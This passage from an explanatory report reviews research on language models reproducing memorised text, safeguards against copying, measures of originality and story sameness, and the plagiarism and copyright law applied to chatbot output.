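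ParaPO rewards a model for paraphrasing memorised passages, which is itself a form of copying. Its tests counted only shared wording, so a model that faithfully retold every passage in new words would have passed. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not target copied events, characters or style.

### Blocking a known run of words

Ippolito and colleagues devised MemFree decoding, which checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete an n-gram in an index of known text, the program sets its probability to zero and the model chooses from the remaining tokens.

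Suppose the index holds every run of four words in "A barge carrying 400 tonnes of gravel struck the Ostrey footbridge on Tuesday night", and a model has memorised that sentence. The filter might step in three times:

| Last three words written | Blocked word | Word written instead |
|---|---|---|
| A barge carrying | 400 | gravel |
| gravel struck the | Ostrey | village |
| footbridge on Tuesday | night | evening |

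The result is "A barge carrying gravel struck the village footbridge on Tuesday evening." It reports the same accident as the source without sharing any run of four words, but it omits the weight of the load and the name of the village. If the model's next choice after "400" had been "300", the filter would have allowed a false figure.

Ippolito and colleagues checked for copied runs of ten tokens, which leaves most ordinary phrases unblocked. They stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored run but occasionally reports one that was never stored. For the 800 gigabytes of the Pile, an index of only the repeated runs took 1.6 gigabytes, and an index of all runs took 40.5. The smaller index is practical, but it leaves out text that appears only once, such as an exclusive that nobody reprinted.

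### Why an exact rule lets near-copies through

Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree to show the limits of filters like it. The filter ensures that no run of ten tokens from its index ever appears in the output. They ran it on models with up to 6 billion weights, giving each model 50 tokens from the Pile to continue.

Similarity to the true text usually fell a lot. In some cases, though, the filter changed only about one token in ten, and a reader would still have called the result a copy. Many of these copies were lists of numbers. Others differed from the source in spelling, punctuation or spacing, or had "&" for "and", though the prompts had not asked for such changes. When the filter removed the most likely token, the next most likely was often a trivial variant, after which the model returned to the memorised passage.

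The same thing happened with a commercial product, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When the researchers gave Copilot the beginnings of widely duplicated documents, it sometimes continued them with altered capitals or small errors, and the filter did not block them.

They conclude that filters for exact copies are necessary but insufficient, and that measuring only exact copies understates memorisation. Counting near-copies as well, using a similarity score, as much as doubled the number of memorised passages in their tests. But they don't trust that score to replace the exact-match rule, because it may flag passages a person wouldn't call copies and miss some that a person would. The version of Copilot and the models they tested are old, but the limitation still applies, because a rule that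 blocks only identical strings permits anything that isn't identical.

### Checking the finished text

A filter can also wait until the answer is complete. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, describe a system called BloomScrub, which works in a loop:

1. Look up every run of 25 characters in an index of protected texts, and join overlapping matches into longer quotations.
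2. If any quotation exceeds a chosen limit, send the answer to a rewriting model with a list of the offending quotations.
3. Check again, and repeat up to a set number of times.
4. If a long quotation remains, refuse to answer.

The refusal guarantees that no quotation above the limit from an indexed text can reach the user. The researchers tested it on two sets of news articles, giving a model the first 200 tokens of each article to continue. The table shows the longest match between any answer and the real article, and the score on factual questions about the articles.

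| Method | Longest match, set 1 | Longest match, set 2 | Questions, set 1 | Questions, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 542 characters | 314 | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| Prompt against copying | 542 | 575 | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8% | 27.7% |

BloomScrub kept the facts because its designers wanted it to. They measured how much of the original article's information survived the rewriting and counted a high score as success. The system therefore deliberately turns copied news into retold news, which would not help an editor worried about an uncredited exclusive.

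### Asking for original text

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model in the prompt not to copy. When Aerni and colleagues reran part of their experiment with an instruction not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap rate of the Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16% to about 6%, and the rates of the GPT and Claude models fell by at least three percentage points. But some outputs still contained matching strings of 600 to 700 characters. Anthropic's standard instructions for Claude, which don't ask for originality, also lowered the average a little but made no difference to matches longer than about 100 characters.

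A prompt can discourage stock phrases, which probably explains much of the fall in the average, but it doesn't let the model look anything up. The ParaPO experiments suggest that models can learn to tell memorised text from a paraphrase, but that an instruction alone does little to make them use this ability. Telling Tulu 3 8B not to copy reduced its 11-token matches in creative writing only from 8.7% to 8.4%, while combining the instruction with special training reduced them to 6.3%.

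### What happened to plots and characters

In CopyBench, Chen and colleagues tested three of these safeguards on copied wording and on borrowed plots and characters. They also scored fact recall out of 100, based on short answers to questions about the novels.

| Model | Safeguard | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | None | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
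| Llama 3 70B | Prompt against copying | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Chat training | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | None | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 23.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Chat training | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 21.3 |

MemFree removed nearly all the literal copying but left the stories' events and characters unchanged. A character's name is only one or two words, so it can't complete a long run of copied words by itself, and a model can describe Tom Robinson's trial in many different wordings. Short answers also explain why MemFree didn't lower scores on the factual questions, where answers averaged under three words.

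Chat training cut all three kinds of copying in Llama 3 70B. In Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, however, it raised the number of stories with copied events from about 23 to about 35 out of 1,770, and in Llama 2 13B, one openly documented recipe raised their share from 0.3% to 1.5%. Both increases involve few stories. Llama 3's fact recall also fell by a quarter, so its chat version may borrow less partly because it recalls less about the novels. Companies keep their chat training data secret, and Chen and colleagues could not say what caused the reductions.

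### Safeguards aimed at meaning

Newer methods try to act on content. Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, work on the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes for each token. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, translates this list into a much longer one that is mostly zeros and whose entries tend to stand for single concepts. They score each entry:

score = chance that the entry is higher for a copyrighted passage than for an ordinary one

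A score of 0.5 means no preference. SCOPE selects the highest-scoring entries and sets them to zero whenever they become strongly active during writing.

On news articles, Gemma 2 9B's output with SCOPE was less similar in meaning to the original than a randomly chosen rival method's output 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% for MemFree. The model's score on questions about the protected articles fell slightly, from 60.9 to 59.4, and its general knowledge score fell from 67.3 to 66.7. But these win rates only rank the methods, so they don't show how much paraphrase remained. The entries might also respond to journalistic or literary prose in general rather than to particular works. The experiment had models continue existing texts, so it provides little evidence about new stories with old plots.

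*Anchored Decoding* (2026) pairs the main model with a small one that has read only public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step the program combines their probabilities:

combined probability ∝ (small model's probability)^w × (main model's probability)^(1 − w)

The weight w rises when the two models' predictions differ too much, subject to a total allowance for the whole answer. Suppose only two words are possible, and the main model gives the memorised word a probability of 99% while the small model gives it 10%. With w at one half, the memorised word's probability is about 77%. Over ten such words in a row, the chance of an exact copy drops from about 90% to 7%.

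The researchers compared methods at settings that removed at least three-quarters of the excess copying. With Llama 3.1 70B as the main model, web searches supported 53% of the claims in its biographies, against 37% with MemFree, and its fluency was 4.02 out of 5, against 3.18. For the small model alone, 9% of claims were supported and fluency was 3.0. Writing took about 1.1 times as long.

The method also reduced borrowed characters in a small test, and it balanced low copying with fluency better than the rival methods. That makes sense, since a model that wasn't trained on a novel gives the names of the novel's characters a low probability. This is a drawback for news, because the name of an obscure witness or barge owner is unfamiliar too. As the researchers loosened the limit, accuracy about little-known people recovered more slowly than accuracy about famous ones.

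*ISACL* predicts literal copying before the model writes anything. For Llama 3.1 70B, this took 0.14 seconds, while generating a passage and comparing it with the original text took 1.68 seconds. The predictions were 94% to 100% accurate, but the researchers had discarded the middle cases, which are the hardest to classify. They leave paraphrase and similar ideas to future work.

Checking plots directly would require something like Scharrenberg and Sun's PSALM tests, and someone would still have to find the right source among millions of books.

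### What a newsroom can check, and what only the developer can

An editor can search for distinctive phrases, run plagiarism software, and trace every quotation to a recording or a named report. The useful clues to retelling are specific details the writer didn't supply, such as an exact sum of money. If nobody in the newsroom can say where such a detail came from, it needs a source before publication. A novelist can search for a plot's unusual turns in combination, though this will miss obscure books.

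A publisher can also run an output check like BloomScrub's, which needs no access to the model's weights or training data and works whether the model memorized a text or found it through a web search. The check's length limit determines which copied phrases it catches. Alex Preston's review in the *New York Times* shared the words "to a country of contradictions" with the *Guardian*'s review. The phrase is 30 characters long, so a 25-character index would find it if the index included the *Guardian* review, but a check with a 50-character limit would miss it.

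Only the developer of a closed model can search its training data, count how often an article appears there, or block tokens as the model writes. Aerni and colleagues therefore argue that developers may ultimately be responsible for preventing accidental copying. In their 2024 tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error labelled "RECITATION", and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. Long copies still got through, so an answer that arrives without an error may still contain copied text.

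## Originality: new wording, new plots and variety

Most safeguards against copying change a model's wording. BloomScrub, for example, succeeds when the sentences are new, even if the news they report has been published before. Originality can mean wording that nobody has used before or content that the writer did not take from a source. A set of texts can also be varied, meaning that its stories differ from one another. Studies of recycling often measure one of these qualities and draw conclusions about another.

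Any of them can occur alone. Suppose a chatbot writes a hundred stories:

| What the hundred stories have in common (invented examples) | New wording | New content | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each retells *Cinderella* in fresh sentences | Yes | No | No |
| Each tells the same new plot, pieced together from sentences in old books | No | Yes | No |
| Each recites a different fairy tale word for word | No | No | Yes |
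| Each sends a lighthouse keeper through nearly the same plot, which no earlier book contains | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row has a long-standing precedent in the cento, a poem made entirely of lines from other poems. The last row comes closest to what current chatbots do when a user asks for a story and gives no details.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, devised a score for new wording called the Creativity Index. For a chosen length L, a program searches a large collection of web text for every run of L or more words in the text under test. It then computes:

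uniqueness(L) = words outside every matching run of L or more words ÷ all words

Creativity Index = uniqueness(5) + uniqueness(6) + … + uniqueness(12)

The researchers chose this range because nearly every text contains many shorter matches, while runs of more than 12 words rarely match anything. Suppose a 100-word story shares a run of five words with one web page and a separate run of eight words with another. Its uniqueness is 0.87 at five words, 0.92 at six, seven and eight, and 1 from nine upwards, so its index is 7.63 out of a possible 8. The overlap rate instead rises as more of the text matches, and it is less sensitive because it excludes matches shorter than 50 characters, or about nine words.

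Lu and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the opening sentence of a novel excerpt, a poem or a speech, and compared the results with professional writing, using a reference corpus of 900 million web documents. The human texts scored 52.2% higher than the models' on novels, 31.1% higher on poems and 115.3% higher on speeches, an average of 66.2%. The novels give the cleanest comparison because they came out after the corpus was collected. The poems and speeches were older, so the researchers first removed documents that copied or quoted them from the corpus.

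When the program also counted close paraphrases as matches, the human lead on novels grew to 102.5%, so some of the models' longer phrases were new only in their exact wording. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. Later training to give answers people prefer lowered the models' index by 30.1% on average.

The matches in the models' texts also came from fewer web documents. About 13 were enough to account for half the words of a typical machine text, compared with 41 for a human one. Lu and colleagues warn that an overlap doesn't prove that a model memorised a specific document.

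The human baseline is also demanding because it is made up of published novelists, popular poets and famous speakers. Scores vary widely even among published writers. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, a bigger gap than the one between human poets and the models.

GPT-4 needed a different test because much of its training data was newer than the reference corpus, so its wording would have looked too original. The researchers instead compared its novel-writing with text from three other recent models, and human writers scored 30.3% higher on this version of the index. The result shows that GPT-4 writes more like other chatbots than novelists do, but it does not show that GPT-4 reuses more of its training text.

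### Unusual wording and good writing

The Creativity Index counts unfamiliar word runs, which cannot fully measure creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions in 50 passages from *New Yorker* fiction and 50 that two open models had written from summaries of them. An expression counted as creative if the writer found that it made sense both by itself and in context, and was novel. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could also measure how unusual each expression was compared with that data.

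Expressions with more unusual wording were more likely to count as creative, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation of unusualness. Yet about 91% of the ratings for the most unusual quarter of expressions were not "creative". This is weaker evidence against a link between unusual wording and creativity than it seems, because the writers judged only about 7% of the expressions they were given to be novel. Stronger evidence that the two differ is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had more ordinary wording than average.

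One of these was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story. Every part of it is familiar, but a writer admired how it showed the distance between a couple. In a small follow-up test with newer models, GPT-5 wrote of morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", and the judges found that this didn't work in its context. Another reader might like the phrase, and a search for word runs can't show whether an odd phrase is good. In the open models' writing, the more unusual an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. The human passages showed no such pattern.

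Tutone and colleagues compared the index with ordinary readers' opinions of whole stories, 100 from Reddit and 100 from five recent models. Its correlation with the readers' creativity ratings was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was no higher than 0.11 for any of the ten other qualities that the readers rated, including originality and surprise. A language model used as a judge gave every machine-written story full marks for originality and creativity, but readers saw no significant difference between human and machine stories on either. The judge's scores for surprise in the human stories were almost unrelated to the readers' scores.

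The index also works poorly outside fiction. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a version that runs from 0 to 1. Human plot summaries scored 0.72 and machine-written ones 0.53. But unconventional solutions to practical problems scored 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75, while accepted and rejected research papers both scored 0.71. Research papers usually present new ideas in the standard phrases of their field. The researchers had also labelled all the machine-written plots uncreative in advance, so the plot result shows that the index can tell people from models, but not that it can tell good plots from dull ones. The size of a gap also depends on the range of run lengths, and can double when that range changes from 5–7 words to 5–11.

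A high index is therefore good evidence that a text does not repeat long strings from the reference corpus, but it is poor evidence that the text is creative and no evidence that its plot is new.

### Recall or recombination

Xie and colleagues asked how far GPT-3 recycles stories from memory instead of making up new ones. Readers rated its news stories highly as storytelling. A sceptic could argue that these ratings are no evidence that GPT-3 can invent a story, because some of the names and events came from real reports and part of the credit belongs to the reporters.

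When language models are criticized for recycling old material, the usual reply is that people also create from old material. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) cites the creativity researcher Margaret Boden, who described one kind of creativity as combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The paper turns this into a procedure in which a language model finds a useful parallel in an unexpected place, extracts the mechanism that makes it work, and applies that mechanism to the new problem.

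A storyteller can also reuse the mechanism of an old plot. In Sophocles' play, Oedipus investigates a killing and discovers that he is the killer. The mechanism is an investigator who turns out to be the culprit. A new story could use it in the invented village of Ostrey, where an engineer investigates why the footbridge gave way so easily and finds the mistake in her own old drawings. Few people would call that plagiarism, although the idea is more than two thousand years old.

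Language models can find some links between unrelated things. Schapiro (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, tested 35 models and found they were 10 to 16 percentage points better at associations and analogies than at blends, which merge two things into a coherent new one. Even the strongest models struggled to find the shared idea that a blend needs.

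The reply is right that old parts can make a new work, but originality also depends on how large the parts are and how many places they come from. The engineer's story takes one mechanism from Oedipus. A story that took its whole chain of events from a single novel would not be original, even if its writer called the process recombination. Each case has to be judged by what the model took.

Originality also has to be judged differently in news and fiction, because invention is a fault in a news report. GPT-3's account of the Racing Santander boycott wrongly placed a real protest from the second match in the stadium of the first. A news report is original when it establishes a new fact or draws a connection that nobody had drawn. A model working from memory can't interview witnesses to establish new facts, but it might draw a new connection, for instance by noticing that the same company owned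 the barges in three old accidents. The sceptics are right that GPT-3's news stories weren't new, but inventing more would have made them worse.

The objection has more force in fiction, because a reader who asks for a new story expects an invented one. However, the evidence for wholesale retelling is modest. Xie and colleagues found it in one of the ten fiction outputs they checked, and CopyBench found it in a few per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's stories. Neither test could find plots from obscure books, so some of the other stories may also be retellings. Still, in many of them the model must have combined parts from many places or filled the gaps itself.

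Models seem to combine rather predictable elements. Russell and colleagues described each of 61,608 stories by 304 storytelling choices, such as whether the plot jumps in time and whether the hero's own decision causes the ending. Using these choices and no information about style, a program scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling human stories from those of five models. The models tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human writers used more flashbacks and gave their heroes choices that were harder to judge.

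The researchers use rarity as a rough measure of originality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human stories had an average rarity of 0.71 and the machine-written ones 0.49. The collection contains five machine-written stories for every human one, so some of the difference may arise because the models' habits are more common in it. Still, the difference helps to explain how readers can find a single machine story as creative as a human one, since they haven't read the other machine stories.

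### The second left and the lighthouse keeper

In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up!*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's reply and had it write the rest 100 times. None of the 100 endings resembles Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he says the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

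To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues cut each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At every earlier point in the story, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then checked whether each one contained a similar plot event, ignoring names and other details. The score for a segment is:

score = weighted average of −ln(share of continuations with a similar event)

An event that appears in 10 of the 20 continuations contributes 0.69 to the score, and one that appears in a single continuation contributes 3.0. Continuations from earlier points get more weight, because an event that a model can produce from the first lines alone is especially predictable. The score had a correlation of 0.55 with how surprising four readers found each segment.

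The study tested 50 Reddit stories and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote from the same openings. The human stories scored clearly higher for originality. The two models also wrote stories similar to each other's. Llama's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher when GPT-4, rather than Llama, wrote the alternative continuations used for comparison, while the human stories led by more than 6 points. The openings were partly responsible for the predictable stories, since those that led models to write them tended to do the same to people.

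*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* shows how little stories can vary when the request gives no opening. Hamilton and Mimno sent "Write a story" and four similar requests 1,000 times each to four small models (OLMo 7B, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, "lighthouse", and seven occupations, such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

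Some of the 11 words, such as "baker" and "mayor", are fairly common in fiction. But the stories averaged only 640 words, so if they used the 11 words as often as published novels do, at most about 5% of the stories would contain any of those words.

The researchers looked for the cause in 2,700 contemporary novels and in OLMo 3's public training data. They separated the web text used for the main training from the smaller set of examples used afterwards to turn the model into a chatbot. The table gives occurrences per million words.

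| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in the main training data | Fiction in the later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

None of the sources comes close to the rates in the generated stories. Even in the later training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was larger in the last stages (10.9%, against 3.0% in the first), so those stages may have had an outsized effect. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that this training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, both common in the other stories, and leaves harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. They used small models to save money, and say that larger ones from the same families behave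 similarly.

More detailed requests help less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by people and by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, based on 44 story ideas from Reddit. They paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other. The task was to read one story and decide which of two others had the more similar narrative.

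When people were given a model's story and asked whether a different model's story or a human one was more similar to it, they picked the model's 91.1% of the time. An automatic method made the same kind of judgement for all ten models, and for most of them it chose another story by the same model 80–90% of the time. When the first story was by a person, it chose another human story only 30.8% of the time, so it usually rated a person's story as more like a machine's than like another person's.

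That sounds like evidence that the models had copied people, but there is a simpler explanation. A point in the middle of a scattered group is usually closer to each member than the members are to one another. For independent points:

average squared distance between two points = 2 × average squared distance from a point to the centre

Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the strongest models write something like the average human story. Showing the models the earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible did little to increase variety. Raising the temperature also did little, except in a version of OLMo that had not gone through the last stages of training.

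### Why sameness is not a source

A model's stories can resemble each other without being copied from an earlier text. If a hundred stories have the same plot, the model may have taken it from one book, or that plot may be the most probable output each time.

Training can produce such a preference without any dominant source. Suppose a model names 1% of its heroes Elias, and the people or programs grading its answers slightly prefer stories with that name. If each of eight rounds of training raises the odds of the name by half, its share grows to about 21%. These numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the example shows how a name can become far more common in a model's stories than in the texts it was trained on.

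Experiments on open models support the idea that later training does much of the narrowing. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four successive versions of one OLMo model the beginnings of human stories to continue. Human stories from the *New Yorker* are uneven, with some passages that stay on one subject and others that jump abruptly to a new one. The version with only the main training showed 8.0% less of this unevenness than the human originals, the next version 15.1% less, and the last two 22.2% less. Strong emotions such as conflict and surprise also gave way to neutral sentences. The comparison between the first two versions is less reliable because the first received only the text, while the later three also received an instruction, which was the same for all of them. The style of the human stories varied widely with where they had been published, but after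 the later training the continuations had much the same style whatever story they continued.

Stories in the data can also be alike without being copied. The stories that Russell and colleagues found to be so alike in plot hardly ever shared a run of 13 words with the human original. Xu and colleagues found no sign that memorisation affected their scores. In their Kafka example, the policeman gives directions past a bakery. Kafka's story is easy to find on the web, and a model that had recited it would have given the policeman's original answer. Thennal D K and Hatzel make a similar point about the Reddit stories. If the models had been repeating those from memory, their output should have resembled particular human stories much more than it resembled other models' output.

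A given lighthouse story could still have a source. Several models could have learned the same plot from the same book, or from one another, since developers often train new chatbots on older chatbots' answers. To show copying, someone would have to find the earlier story and show that the model's version resembles it more closely than the models' usual lighthouse stories do. A novelist who published a book about a lighthouse keeper called Elias in 2015 would find thousands of apparent imitations, most of which the models would probably have written without it.

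It is just as easy to mistake varied output for original writing. A chatbot that recited a different forgotten short story at every request would score very well on any test of variety. If the stories were too obscure to be in the reference corpus, it would also score very well on the Creativity Index.

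## Facts, expression and credit: when reuse is wrong

Tracing a chatbot's lighthouse story to a particular novel would show where the story came from, but not whether anyone had done wrong. Two separate rules bear on that question, one about credit and one about permission.

Plagiarism is using someone's work without credit. Editors and universities enforce the rule against it, as the *New York Times* did when it stopped commissioning Alex Preston. Courts enforce copyright, which generally requires permission to reuse protected work. Its best-known exception is American fair use, which judges decide case by case.

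Credit doesn't replace permission. A Munich court held in 2025 that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright when they gave users the words of well-known German songs, even though nobody was misled about who wrote them. If a mathematician asks a chatbot for a proof, gets somebody else's argument in new words and publishes it as new, that is plagiarism but probably not infringement, because American copyright law doesn't protect ideas, however they are worded.

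The table applies both rules to a chatbot's retelling, in entirely new sentences, of the invented barge report and of Harper Lee's novel.

| Retelling | Plagiarism? | Infringement? |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter's exclusive on why the barge was off course, with no credit | Yes | Usually not, because the findings are facts |
| The same, credited to the reporter | No | Usually not |
| *To Kill a Mockingbird* with new names and no credit | Yes | Probably, if it keeps enough of the plot and characters |
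| The same, labelled as a retelling of Lee's novel | No | Probably, unless an exception such as parody applies |

So a credit line gives the reporter most of what she could ask for, while Lee's estate would still have a case.

### Who plagiarises

Copying can be wrong even without an intention to deceive, so a program's lack of intention doesn't settle whether it has plagiarized. In 1976 an American judge found that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", while accepting that he had copied it subconsciously. Many universities also punish careless copying. The bigger difficulty with calling a model a plagiarist is that it can't be held responsible for what it wrote, whereas a newspaper can drop a reviewer who copies.

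In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) nevertheless blames how the software works. Writing about science, he defines plagiarism as reproducing someone's work without attribution. A language model keeps no record linking a passage to the documents behind it, and if the user asks for references afterwards, it often invents them. Even when a chatbot has just retrieved the right documents, it does not reliably link its claims to them. Misattribution is therefore built into generation whatever the user intends, and Mossel calls the result automated plagiarism.

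In one account, a chatbot is usually careful not to claim a discovery. When a researcher asks whether a result is new, the chatbot answers that it found nothing in a search, and the researcher then announces the result as new.

Mossel is right that current models can't reliably name their sources, but it doesn't follow that any given passage has one. He accepts that models sometimes give correct credit and that common knowledge belongs to nobody. He also expects, rather than measures, that much recent research contains automated plagiarism. The studies he cites found verbatim copying and widespread use of language models in papers, which is some way short of finding borrowed ideas in them. (He discloses that he used Claude and Gemini to write his own paper.)

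His argument does strengthen the case against developers, because they chose the training data and, for closed models, only they can search it. Mossel wants anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system to publish the training code, the searchable data, the model and the full record of the conversation. The model and the conversation record would have settled most of the questions about Preston's review.

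But a developer doesn't put its name on the review. The person who does is claiming it as their own work, and plagiarism rules punish people who make that claim falsely. It seems fairest to call that person the plagiarist, even if they were only careless, and to blame the developer for selling a writing tool that gives no warning when it copies. Mossel's own first remedy is also for the user to check whether a result already exists before claiming it.

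### Free facts and protected plots

The leading American case on copying facts is *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural had published a phone directory of its customers in Kansas, and Feist, a rival publisher, copied from it after Rural refused to sell it a licence. Feist's directory had 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four for fictitious people whom Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court still ruled for Feist, holding that names, towns and phone numbers are facts, that alphabetical order involves no creativity, and that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright.

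The reporter who spent months on the barge is in much the same position as Rural. She and her paper own her sentences, and perhaps an unusual selection or arrangement of the material, but not the facts she uncovered.

The usual starting point for judging copied plots is *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Anne Nichols had written a hit play in which a Jewish and an Irish family feud after their children marry in secret, and Universal made a film with a similar outline. Judge Learned Hand wrote that protection can't stop at the exact text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". He added that removing a play's incidents one at a time gives ever more general versions of it, until only the theme is left. Protection ends somewhere in that series, and Hand thought nobody would ever be able to say exactly where. Nichols lost because the film shared only the general outline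 and some stock characters.

Under Hand's approach, anyone may use the idea of an investigator who turns out to be the culprit. A story that retells Tom Robinson's trial, verdict and death in Lee's order, with Scout and Atticus renamed, is much closer to protected expression. No fixed number of shared events marks the boundary, so CopyBench's threshold of more than five is a convenience for researchers and has no legal meaning.

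*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* describes the same contrast as thin and thick protection. A court first sets aside the facts, ideas and stock elements, and the remaining expression determines how much protection the work gets. Novels have thick protection, which covers distinctive characters, relationships and narrative structure even after heavy rewording. News articles that mainly convey facts have thin protection, which the paper says protects only against verbatim copying.

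That last statement is too strong. American judges have recently let publishers sue over summaries that weren't verbatim.

### Summaries in the New York courts

In *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, novelists including George R. R. Martin sued over ChatGPT's outputs as well as its training. Their examples included a summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein declined to dismiss the claim about outputs. He found that a reasonable reader could see them as substantially similar to the novels, because the summary condensed their setting, plot and characters.

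*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* raised the same issue for news. A group of publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, partly over summaries that they said were detailed enough to replace their articles. Cohere answered that the summaries conveyed only facts. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim go ahead because some summaries might also have followed the articles' expression.

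Both judges refused to dismiss the claims, which means only that the claims could succeed if the evidence supports them. Neither judge decided that a summary infringed, and fair use was still to be argued. But the rulings make it risky to assume that new wording is always enough to avoid infringement. Lemley and Cooper note that a California court has dismissed the broader claim that everything a model writes infringes the books it was trained on, so an author has to point to a particular output.

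According to Lemley and Cooper, the court in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft also refused to dismiss the claim that the outputs were too similar to the newspaper's articles. Microsoft has since asked the Manhattan court to rule in its favour on the ground that training on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

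Even if Microsoft wins on that point, the dispute over what the chatbots write may continue. Two California judges found in 2025 that training on books was fair use, but *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* points out that the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of infringing outputs.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court concerns a retold news story. A Hungarian firm called Like Company runs a free website about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. A user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article.

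According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini answered that a special pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, would be built on the Tihany peninsula, and that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a full pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

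Like Company is suing under a right, separate from copyright, that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications. Novelists don't have this right. Before the judges rule in such a case, an adviser called an Advocate General proposes an answer. Szpunar (2026) published his proposal, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, on 3 November.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, Szpunar thinks the publishers' right protects the investment in a publication and gives nobody a monopoly on the news itself. Facts therefore stay free. Whether a chatbot's use of an article infringes depends on two things:

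- whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall
- whether the answer only reports the facts, or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original

Rijo reports that, on this view, paraphrase alone does not make an answer lawful, and that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles had implicitly agreed to the use. But Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably didn't meet the test for infringement.

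The test suits soft plagiarism better than a search for copied strings does, because it depends on whether the retelling replaces the report. It would still leave much of the harm to reporters unaddressed. A two-sentence answer that gives away an exclusive finding may satisfy most readers without copying any of the article's expression. The rule also protects publishers from copying but not from invented details that a chatbot attributes to them, as in the dolphin summary. Szpunar himself writes that intellectual property law can address only a small part of what AI is changing.

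He would hold the chatbot's provider liable if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. If they do answer, he thinks the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits automated analysis of lawfully accessible works, generally covers training. The dispute is mostly about pages that Gemini retrieved. According to Hong of Courthouse News, when a judge pressed Google on memorisation at the hearing, its lawyer conceded that nobody can completely rule out the reproduction of existing text, but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

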